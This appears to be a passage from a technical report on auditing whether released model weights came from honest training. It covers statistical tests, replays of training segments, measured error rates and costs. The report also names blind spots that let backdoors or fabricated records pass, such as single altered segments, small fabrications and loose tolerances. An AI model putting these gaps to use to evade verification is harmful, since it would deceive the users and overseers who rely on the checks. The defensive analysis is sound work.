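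Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found the same problem in software that detects computer break-ins. The calculation assumes a small installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. Even if the software flagged all 20, two-thirds of its alarms would be right only if it falsely flagged no more than about one in 100,000 harmless records. Axelsson also cites studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most people would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

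Nobody knows the base rate of alteration among published models, and it probably depends on why the checker chose the release. If a quarter of the releases checked because of a credible tip were altered, 81% of rejections among them at α = 5% would be correct.

A follow-up test can also help if it measures something new. Scoring the same release again on the same benchmark would mostly repeat the error, because an honest release that happens to be unusual stays unusual. Suppose the checker replays parts of the training run for every rejected release. If the replays catch 90% of altered releases and reject 1% of honest ones, and their errors are independent of the original test's, about 58 altered and 5 honest releases remain rejected, so 92% of the rejections are correct. The follow-up test still misses the 36 altered releases that passed the original test.

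### Letting costs choose the tolerance

A false rejection can delay a release and damage an honest developer's reputation, while a false acceptance can lead people to use a model with a hidden backdoor. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a similar dilemma in computer security. Acting on every alarm is expensive because so many alarms are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. The cost of each error can help settle where to set the tolerance:

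expected cost per release = (1 − π) × α × R + π × β × A

Here π is the base rate, R the cost of a false rejection and A the cost of a false acceptance. Raising the tolerance lowers α but raises β. For the bell curves above, the expected cost is lowest when the tolerance lies

Δ / (2σ) + (σ / Δ) × ln[(1 − π)R / (πA)]

standard deviations above the honest mean. With a shift of 2σ and a base rate of 1%, this gives the following results.

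| Cost of a false acceptance relative to a false rejection | Best tolerance above the honest mean | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.30σ | 0.05% | 90% |
| 10 times as high | 2.15σ | 1.6% | 56% |
| 100 times as high | 0.99σ | 16% | 16% |

The conventional 5% false-rejection rate has no special status. If false acceptances and false rejections are equally harmful, even the best tolerance lowers the expected loss by only about 5% compared with accepting every release untested, so the test is hardly worth running. If a false acceptance is 100 times as harmful as a false rejection, the best tolerance cuts the expected loss by about two-thirds.

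The harm from a false rejection depends on what the checker does next. If a failed test only leads to private questions and a few replays, R is small and a fairly high α makes sense. A checker who would publish the result straight away needs a much lower α.

### SciCheck's measured error rates

Nguyen and colleagues measured how often SciCheck makes each kind of error. The system combines a statistical check of the whole run with replays of randomly chosen segments.

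For the statistical check, the verifier trains a reference model by the stated recipe and records summary statistics at every step, such as the size of the gradient and the loss. A separate model, the judge, learns what these statistics normally look like. SciCheck rejects a submitted run if the judge finds more than 30% of its steps abnormal, if more than 5% of steps nearly repeat the step one pass through the data earlier, or if the *effective signal* is below 40% of the reference run's. The effective signal measures how far the gradient's entries agree in direction:

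effective signal = (mean of the entries)² / mean of the squared entries

The verifier draws ten segments of 50 steps each to replay. For each segment, it divides the reproduction error by the distance the weights moved in the replay. The run fails if any of these ratios reaches the tolerance, which is ten times the largest ratio the verifier found when replaying parts of the reference run.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of network with about 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 parameters. Of the 2,700 submitted runs, 1,620 were in the main experiment and 1,080 were in control experiments with different reference runs. Some runs were honest. In the others, the researchers reversed the signs of gradient entries, corrupted training labels or images, or fabricated the last part of the record. Each alteration affected 10%, 30% or 50% of the entries, examples or steps.

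They summarised accuracy with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × altered runs rejected / (2 × altered runs rejected + honest runs rejected + altered runs accepted)

A perfect test scores 1. They calculated F1 for groups of five altered and 15 honest runs, so rejecting every run would score 0.40.

| Network | F1 | Honest runs rejected | Altered runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier of particle-physics data | 0.966 | 0% | 4.4% |
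| Classifier of cat and dog photos | 0.906 | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct images of digits | 0.976 | 0% | 3.7% |

These averages depend on the mix of alterations. SciCheck rejected every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data, and all its false acceptances were fabricated records. It accepted 31% to 47% of fabricated records when a tenth of the run was fabricated, 2% to 4% when three-tenths was, and none when half was.

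F1 also depends on the base rate of altered runs, which was 25% in each group. If the base rate were 1% and the photo classifier's error rates stayed the same, about 18% of its rejected runs would actually have been altered.

The zero rejection rates for honest runs are also uncertain. Each is based on 135 runs, which would limit the true rate to about 2.2% with 95% confidence if the runs were independent. But each group of 15 shared one reference run, so each rate depends on only nine reference runs. In a further analysis, Nguyen and colleagues tuned the statistical check to reject fewer than 5% of honest runs, then tested it with a new seed. It rejected 5.2%, 6.7% and 9.6% of honest runs on the three networks, mostly because one reference run for each network was unusual. They suggest calibrating on several reference runs.

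### What each layer of SciCheck misses

Nearly all of the system's accuracy came from the replays. On their own, they matched the full system on two of the networks and did slightly better on the photo classifier, with an F1 of 0.922, because the statistical check had rejected some honest runs there. The statistical check alone scored between 0.28 and 0.41 at its original settings, and between 0.43 and 0.61 after tuning.

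The statistical check is best at catching reversed gradients. Reversing a random share s of the entries shrinks their mean to about 1 − 2s times its former value but leaves their squares unchanged, so the effective signal shrinks to about (1 − 2s)² times its former value. Reversing 30% of the entries leaves 16% of the signal, well below the 40% limit. Reversing 10% leaves 64%, and the effective-signal test caught none of those runs on two networks and 29% on the third.

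The statistical check could not reliably detect fabricated records at any setting, because it relies on statistics that the trainer reports, and those in the fabricated records looked normal. Given a random fabricated run and a random honest one, the researchers' detectors ranked the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

The verifier can miss a false segment if it does not draw that segment for replay, or if the segment's error stays within the tolerance. The photo classifier's arithmetic varied between repeats, and its tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the reference run. A segment that the trainer skipped entirely would have an error of 1, so a tolerance of 0.84 leaves little room to detect smaller changes. One fabricated run passed even though the verifier drew a partly fabricated segment, because the segment's error of 0.58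 was within the tolerance of 0.65.

Checking one run with SciCheck took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as training the model again. Most of that time went to the reference run, and the replays took less than 1.5 seconds.

### How many segments to check

Suppose that a share s of the recorded segments is false and the checker replays k segments at random. Each draw has a probability of 1 − s of landing on a genuine segment. The false record escapes only if every draw does, so

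chance of catching it ≥ 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If 10% of segments are false, the chance of drawing at least one of them is 94.8% with 28 checks and 95.3% with 29. The chance is slightly higher if the checker never draws the same segment twice.

| Share of segments that are false | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

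The number of checks needed depends on the share of the run that is false and hardly at all on the run's length. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* uses a similar formula to calculate how many chips an inspector must examine to find evidence of a forbidden training run. For a run the size of GPT-3's and a 90% chance of detection, it calculates about 243 inspections a year if the developer owns 1,000 chips, and about 24,300 if the developer owns 100,000, because the same run then occupies a share of the chips one hundredth as large.

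SciCheck's ten replays should have accepted at most 35% of runs that were 10% fabricated, 3% of runs that were 30% fabricated, and 0.1% of runs that were 50% fabricated. The measured rates for the replays alone were 31% to 49%, 2% to 4%, and 0%, respectively. Most of the excess over the expected limits came from unlucky draws on the photo classifier.

The bound holds only if the trainer must commit to the whole record before it can learn which segments the checker will draw. Nguyen and colleagues note that revealing a fixed number of draws during training would break this condition, because the trainer would know when the checking was over. They suggest deciding independently for each segment whether to check it.

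The bound also assumes that every false segment fails when the checker replays it. If the tolerance allows for honest variation, some false segments will pass, and each extra check is another chance to reject an honest run. To keep the overall false-rejection rate (α) at 5% over 29 independent checks, each check can have an α of only 0.18%. At that level, a segment whose error has been shifted by 2σ has an 18% chance of failing. If a tenth of the segments had such a shift, 29 checks would catch the run only about 41% of the time, compared with 95% if every false segment failed.

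### Always check the last link

Random sampling works badly when the alteration is confined to one place. If one segment in 1,000 is false, 29 random checks have a 2.9% chance of including it. In SciCheck's experiments, the chance of drawing a particular segment was between 1.5% and 12%. Nguyen and colleagues mention that the replays could easily miss a backdoor planted in a single segment.

An edit made after training is even harder to catch by sampling. It changes only the link between the end of the recorded run and the published file, so every training segment can be genuine even if the published file was altered. The checker must therefore check that link every time rather than sample it.

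The checker compares the released file with the final checkpoint and replays the final segment. The two files should hold exactly the same weights, so this comparison needs no tolerance. If the developer converted the weights to a shorter number format, the checker can apply the same conversion to the checkpoint before comparing. The checker must also verify any averaging or fine-tuning stages after the main run. In *OVIG*, the provider must also commit to the final weights before learning which segments the checker will replay.

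Comparing hashes takes so little compute that all the other joints between segments can be checked too, so only the replays need random sampling. Choi and colleagues also run quick tests on every segment, such as whether the weights moved unusually far, and replay the suspicious segments along with some chosen at random. In their experiments, these tests often detected concentrated additions of data. They acknowledge that the tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

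### Why detection rates do not generalise

The checker can sample honest runs by training reproductions from the recipe, but no recipe defines how dishonest developers behave. Axelsson therefore defines an intrusion detector's detection rate as its result on scenarios already known to be break-ins. The rate could be much lower for a method that nobody included in the test.

A dishonest trainer who knows that a tolerance is loose can exploit it. Testing fixed alterations does not measure this risk, because the people who made them were not trying to get past that particular test. Nguyen and colleagues say they tried only one way of fabricating a record and did not test forgers who adapt to the replays. Their only tests of unauthorised data used corrupted labels and images, so their perfect detection rate on those tests does not show how well SciCheck would detect ordinary text or pictures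 from an undisclosed source. Choi and colleagues warn that a combination of attacks might defeat defences that catch each attack on its own.

A secret test plan is harder to prepare for, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* notes that international nuclear inspectors also keep some of their methods private.

β should be reported with the type and size of the alteration, the number of altered models tested, and the α used. A test that "detects 95% of altered models" could catch every crude forgery but miss every small edit. A table with one row for each alteration would show readers whether the test covers the threat they are concerned about.

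## What the null costs for the largest models

A checker needs at least 19 reproductions to reject a release by rank at α = 5%, and 59 or 99 for firmer guarantees. Researchers can afford that many runs of a small model, but for the largest models they would cost billions of dollars. A checker of those models has to estimate the null distribution more cheaply or test a narrower claim.

### The price of full reproductions

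Sellam and colleagues estimate that each MultiBERT took about 1,728 TPU-hours to train, or 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. The 25 runs together took about 43,000 TPU-hours. Fine-tuning and scoring each model took another 208 GPU-hours and 8 TPU-hours, partly because the researchers tried several learning rates and repeated the fine-tuning five times.

The compute needed rises quickly with model size. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because they had limited computing power. If compute is proportional to parameters times training tokens, their 45 new runs together needed about half as much compute as one run of the largest *Pythia* model, which has 12 billion parameters.

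Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) report GPU-hours for several model sizes in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. On Nvidia's H100 chips, a model with 1.6 billion parameters took 1,536 GPU-hours to train on 160 billion tokens, and one with 8 billion parameters took 3,905 GPU-hours for 80 billion tokens. Even at these sizes, they ran each experiment only once because of the expense. The table assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

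| Model | One run | 19 runs | 59 runs | 99 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion parameters | $3,100 | $58,000 | $181,000 | $304,000 |
| 8 billion parameters | $7,800 | $148,000 | $461,000 | $773,000 |
| Illustrative large model | $100 million | $1.9 billion | $5.9 billion | $9.9 billion |

The last row describes an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so this model would need about 23,000 times as much compute as the one in the first row. At the same efficiency, that is 36 million GPU-hours, which would cost $72 million to $108 million at $2 to $3 an hour. The examples that follow use $100 million.

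### What one reproduction can do with a borrowed spread

A single reproduction shows roughly where honest scores centre, but not how widely they spread. If the checker can estimate the spread from a cheaper source, one full run may be enough for a weak test.

If honest scores follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation σ, the difference between two honest runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. At α = 5%, the tolerance is therefore 1.645 × √2 × σ, or 2.33σ, above the reproduction's score. An alteration that raises the score by 2σ passes 59% of the time. A checker who had to estimate σ from the reproductions would pass 68% of such releases with three reproductions and 55% with five. Knowing σ therefore saves about three runs, or $300 million for the illustrative model.

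The saving is useful only if the borrowed spread is close to the true one. If it is half the true value, the test rejects 21% of honest releases instead of 5%. If it is twice the true value, 97% of the altered releases pass.

### Extrapolating from small models

The obvious way to estimate the spread is from a set of small models trained with many seeds. At the same $2 per GPU-hour, the 45 new PolyPythias runs would cost about $22,000, though the figure could be higher because small models often use GPUs less efficiently. To apply the result to the largest models, the checker has to assume that the spread changes predictably with model size.

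Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained language models with 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters and measured their loss on 204,800 sequences of held-out text. They separated the noise caused by the limited amount of test text from the noise caused by the seed. The noise from limited test text fell as models grew and trained on more data. They measured seed noise at only one size, about 50 million parameters, so their results don't show whether large models vary less between seeds.

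For that size they trained five seeds on 6 billion tokens each. With the best settings, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0027 between seeds, very little of which came from the limited amount of test text. The standard deviation was up to three times as large with higher learning rates or smaller batches, but some of that difference may be luck. With five seeds per setting, a threefold difference in measured standard deviation is just short of statistical significance at the 5% level, and a comparison of many settings will sometimes show a difference that large even when the true spreads are the same.

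Still, settings probably matter, and they normally change with model size. Ajroldi and colleagues' fitted formula for the best learning rate gives a value 18 times lower for a model with 1,000 times as many parameters and the same amount of data. The best batch size changes too. A checker who wants to extrapolate from small models should scale their settings as the developer did, rather than copy the large model's settings.

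It is unclear whether the noise itself rises or falls with model size. Loss varied three times as much between seeds in Kim and colleagues' 300-million-parameter models as in the 50-million-parameter models, but the training recipes differed.

Even if the noise followed a simple rule, a few seeds at small sizes would predict it poorly at large ones. Suppose a checker measures the standard deviation from ten seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes, and the logarithm of the true standard deviation is linear in the logarithm of model size. The checker fits that line and extends it to larger models.

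| Size of the model to predict | Factor by which the predicted standard deviation could be too high or too low (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.3 |
| 400 billion parameters | 4.5 |

A standard deviation 4.5 times too small would raise the false-rejection rate from 5% to 36%, even if the checker knew the centre exactly. Adding a few seeds at one or two billion parameters would help more than adding many at 14 million, because the line would not have to extend as far.

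Rare failures are a worse problem. The only two outliers among the PolyPythias were at the largest size, and Zhang and colleagues found that larger models diverged more often on noisy data. A checker could train hundreds of small models without seeing a failure that is fairly common at full size. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models' representations of linguistic information develop similarly at all five sizes, and they suggest that small models can reliably predict such trends in larger ones. This supports extrapolating typical behaviour, but it is little evidence about rare failures.

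Extrapolating the centre as well would let the checker avoid full-size reproductions, but the predictions may not be accurate enough. Developers already use *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to small runs, to predict the loss of a larger one. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted two such formulas to their models with up to 983 million parameters and tested them on their model with 1.7 billion. The better formula had a typical error of 0.0056 and the other 0.0174. Even the smaller error is twice the seed noise they measured at 50 million parameters. If the noise is similar at the larger size, prediction error alone could make an honest release look two standard deviations away from normal.

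That test extended the formula by less than a factor of two in size, but reaching 400 billion parameters would require extending it by a factor of about 400. The researchers say it remains unclear whether such formulas hold far beyond one order of magnitude. For now, a predicted loss can reveal a gross misstatement, such as a claim to have used half as much data, but it can't replace a reproduction in a test for subtle changes.

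### Branching from a late checkpoint

If the developer publishes a checkpoint from late in training, the checker can start several runs from it, each with different data or a different data order. These branches share everything up to that point, so each takes only a fraction of the compute of a full run.

Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale. They took their 1.6-billion-parameter model at 90% of its training and completed the last 10% three times, each time on a separate set of data. The three resulting models averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 on ten tasks, a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Scores on single tasks varied more, by up to 0.9 points on a test of common sense. Each branch would have taken about 154 GPU-hours, compared with 1,536 for the whole run.

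The researchers used this result to argue that their single runs were reliable. It is weaker evidence for a checker because three scores give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.05 to 0.63 points. The branches also don't capture variation that arose before they split, and under a recipe claim, the release could have had different starting weights and a different data order throughout.

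How much this matters depends on when the differences between honest runs arise. In the bias test on the MultiBERTs, repeating only the fine-tuning produced less than half of the spread between models, although fine-tuning on a new task is not the same as finishing the original training. Suppose that branches also have half the standard deviation of full runs. The checker trains one model with a new seed, makes many branches from it, and sets the tolerance at the branches' average plus 1.645 of their standard deviations. This test rejects 27% of honest releases, because the tolerance is too narrow and the branches all centre on one model that may lie some way from the recipe's average.

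Branches give a valid test of a narrower claim, that the developer followed the recipe from the published checkpoint onwards. If the claim is true, the release is one more branch from that checkpoint. If the developer and the checker both draw the remaining data at random in the same way, the release and the checker's branches are exchangeable, and the rank test applies without any assumption about earlier noise. For the illustrative model, 19 branches over the last 10% would cost $190 million instead of $1.9 billion. They would not test the first 90% of training, which the checker would have to verify in another way.

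A natural place to branch is where the learning rate starts to fall. Ajroldi and colleagues held it constant for most of each run and lowered it over the last 20% of the tokens. With that schedule, a branch from that point would take a fifth of the compute of a full run.

Late branches can also show how far an alteration shifts a score, which the checker needs in order to calculate β. *Pythia* repeated the last 7% of training for four of its models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It used the same data in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. Gender bias on the main test fell at every size, and the largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposite. Performance at predicting the last word of a passage barely changed. A similar experiment on the illustrative model would cost $7 million per branch. It would show only the effects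 of alterations made late in training, and the effects of earlier ones might fade.

### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

The source of variation that takes the least compute to measure is an existing training run. Scores rise and fall from one checkpoint to the next, and measuring this takes no further training. Heineman and colleagues saw accuracy on a set of science questions vary by 1.7 points across the final 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models.

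The correlation they found between this noise and the variation between seeds helps identify erratic benchmarks, but it isn't enough to set a tolerance. Suppose three benchmarks have standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3 points between seeds, and of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points between checkpoints. The correlation is perfect, but a tolerance based on the checkpoint figures would be five times too narrow and would reject 37% of honest releases.

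The checker could measure the ratio on small models and apply it to the large one, but it may not carry over because it depends on how training ends and how far apart the checkpoints are. When the learning rate falls almost to zero, the weights hardly move, so neighbouring checkpoints score almost the same, while runs with different seeds still differ. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart have also had more time to change than checkpoints 100 steps apart. The checker would need small runs with the same schedule and comparable spacing, and would still be extrapolating from small models to a large one.

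Checkpoint noise also gives no estimate of the typical score from honest retraining. The last checkpoints of the released model's run vary around that run's own typical score, and the test is meant to check whether that score is consistent with honest training. If a developer had trained on secret data throughout, the checkpoint noise would still be ordinary.

### Replaying segments

Replays avoid these difficulties because the recorded checkpoint supplies the centre and the honest error is usually small. They test a segment claim rather than a recipe claim, so the developer must have kept the checkpoints. The compute required then depends mainly on segment length.

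Suppose the illustrative run has 200,000 steps and storage costs $20 per terabyte per month. The checker wants a 95% chance of drawing at least one false segment if a tenth of the segments are false. Calibration as in *OVIG*, with five honest segments replayed on ten types of hardware, takes 55 segments of work. A checkpoint with the weights and two running averages in 32-bit numbers takes up 4.8 terabytes.

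| Segment length | Segments to replay | Cost of the replays | Cost of calibration | Storage per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps (1% of the run) | 25 | $25 million | $55 million | $10,000 |
| 200 steps (0.1%) | 29 | $2.9 million | $5.5 million | $96,000 |
| 20 steps (0.01%) | 29 | $0.29 million | $0.55 million | $960,000 |

With segments of 1%, the check costs almost as much as retraining the model once. Segments a tenth as long cut the cost by about nine-tenths, because the number of replays hardly changes. Shortening the segments further saves less. After about nine months of storage, the 20-step segments would cost more in total than the 200-step ones.

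Short segments also add overhead, because the checker has to load a checkpoint for each one and confirm that it matches the developer's commitment. *OVIG* estimates that auditing 5% of a run adds 14.3% to the cost of training with 2,000-step segments, 28.9% with 100-step segments, and more than 15 times the cost of training with single-step segments.

Nguyen and colleagues cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their experiments. After each pass through the data, the trainer publishes a hash of the checkpoints, learns which segments the checker has drawn, and deletes the checkpoints outside those segments. Large language models may see most of their data only once, so a developer would have to divide the run by something other than passes through the data.

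Hardware would limit who could do the replays. A checker would need 60 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the 4.8 terabytes, and a 200-step segment would take 36,000 GPU-hours, or a day and a half on 1,000 GPUs. The calibration would also have to allow for rounding differences between the developer's cluster and a smaller one, and few checkers could assemble ten types of cluster. Using three types instead of ten would cut the cost of calibration on 200-step segments from $5.5 million to $2 million, but the resulting tolerance would cover less hardware.

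None of these sums covers measuring the false-rejection rate. With 29 checks, that rate must be no more than 0.18% per check, and confirming this would take about 1,700 independent honest replays with no false rejections. At $100,000 each, 200-step replays would cost $170 million, more than the original run. A checker could run most of the replays on smaller models, but that would require another extrapolation.

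The rounding records of Srivastava, Arora and Boneh would make calibration unnecessary, but *OVIG* reports that their method adds 4.75 times as much computation as *OVIG*'s and needs about 1,150 times as much storage.

### Why the reported overheads differ so much

Published figures for the cost of checking range from 1.3% to more than 200% of the cost of a training run. The difference comes largely from what each figure includes.

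| Source | Reported cost, compared with training once | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | As little as 1.3% | Loss measurements on 1% of the data | Retraining any segment |
| *OVIG* | 14.3% | Commitments, and five checkers who each audit 5% of the run | Calibration |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 150% to 230% | A full reference run, calibration, the statistical check and ten replays | The cost to the trainer of recording the run |

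The 1.3% figure covers tests of whether a checkpoint fits the data claimed for its segment. Choi and colleagues assume that measuring the loss on an example takes a third as much compute as training on it, so the figure allows for about four measurements of each sampled example. Finding undisclosed extra data would still require retraining, and retraining one of the 18 segments in their main experiments would take 5.6% of the run's compute, over four times as much as all the tests in the 1.3% figure.

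*OVIG*'s figure of 14.3% comes from a modelled run of a million steps that fine-tunes 24.9 million weights of a larger model. Auditing 1% of the run would add an overhead of 3.1%, and auditing 10% would add 28.4%. Calibration on ten GPUs, as in the paper's example, would add about 11% to any of these. The audit's overhead could also be higher than estimated. Five checkers who each replay 5% of the steps do a quarter as many steps as the original training, so an overhead of 14.3% implies that a replayed step takes little more than half as long as an original one. If replayed steps took as long as the original ones, the overhead would be at least 25%.

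SciCheck takes a lot of compute, mostly for its reference run. At 300,000 parameters, the ten replays took between 1.5% and 13% as long as retraining, depending on the network. Those shares were high only because the runs were short, and ten segments of 50 steps would be a negligible part of a large run. Someone checking a large model could therefore drop the statistical check, which added little accuracy, and calibrate on a few honest segments. If many people submit runs of the same recipe, they could also share one reference run.

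### Who might pay

Choi and colleagues point out that a government that re-ran every developer's training would need as much compute as all the developers combined. For 19 reproductions of each model, it would need 19 times as much. Publicly funded reproductions are more realistic for small models that many people study. Sellam and colleagues published the MultiBERTs partly so that later researchers would not have to spend the same compute, and a shared set of reproductions could similarly serve everyone checking releases of one recipe.

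For replays, the developer could pay as a condition of selling to a cautious customer. *OVIG* also requires a deposit, which the company doing the training forfeits if an audit fails. Honest training is the better choice for that company when

(p − η) × (payment + deposit) > training cost saved by cheating + (1 − p) × private benefit of cheating

where p is the chance that the audit catches the cheating and η is the chance that it rejects honest work. Fewer checks lower p, so the deposit has to rise. In *OVIG*'s example, reducing the audit from 10% of the run to 1% cuts the checkers' bill from $12.40 to $1.24 but raises the required deposit from $256 to $2,436.

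For an honest company, a higher expected loss from wrongly forfeiting the deposit offsets most of that saving. The researchers assume that η is 0.5%, so this loss rises from $1.28 to $12.18, almost as much as the audit saves. Deposits also deter only people who respond to money. A developer who plants a backdoor for a hostile government may value it at far more than any deposit a customer could demand.

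The table shows what different budgets would buy for the illustrative $100 million model. The suggested payers are guesses about who could afford the work and have a reason to fund it.

| Budget | What the checker does | Claim the budget can test | Who might pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | Compares the release with the final checkpoint, measures checkpoint noise and trains small models | Only that the published file matches the end of the recorded run | Universities, journalists |
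| About $1.3 million | Measures the loss on 1% of the stated data at several checkpoints | That each segment used the stated data, but not that it used nothing else | A research institute, a large customer |
| About $8 million | Calibrates and replays 29 segments of 200 steps | The segment claim, if a tenth or more of the segments would be false | The developer, a regulator, a group of customers |
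| $100 million | Replays the whole run with exact arithmetic | The run claim | The developer, a government |
| $100 million | Trains one reproduction and borrows the spread from small models | The recipe claim, but only for large alterations and with an uncertain error rate | The developer, a government |
| $190 million | Trains 19 branches over the last 10% of the run | That the developer followed the recipe from the published checkpoint onwards | The developer, a government |
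| $1.9 billion | Trains 19 full reproductions | The recipe claim, at α = 5% | Probably nobody, except in a dispute between governments |
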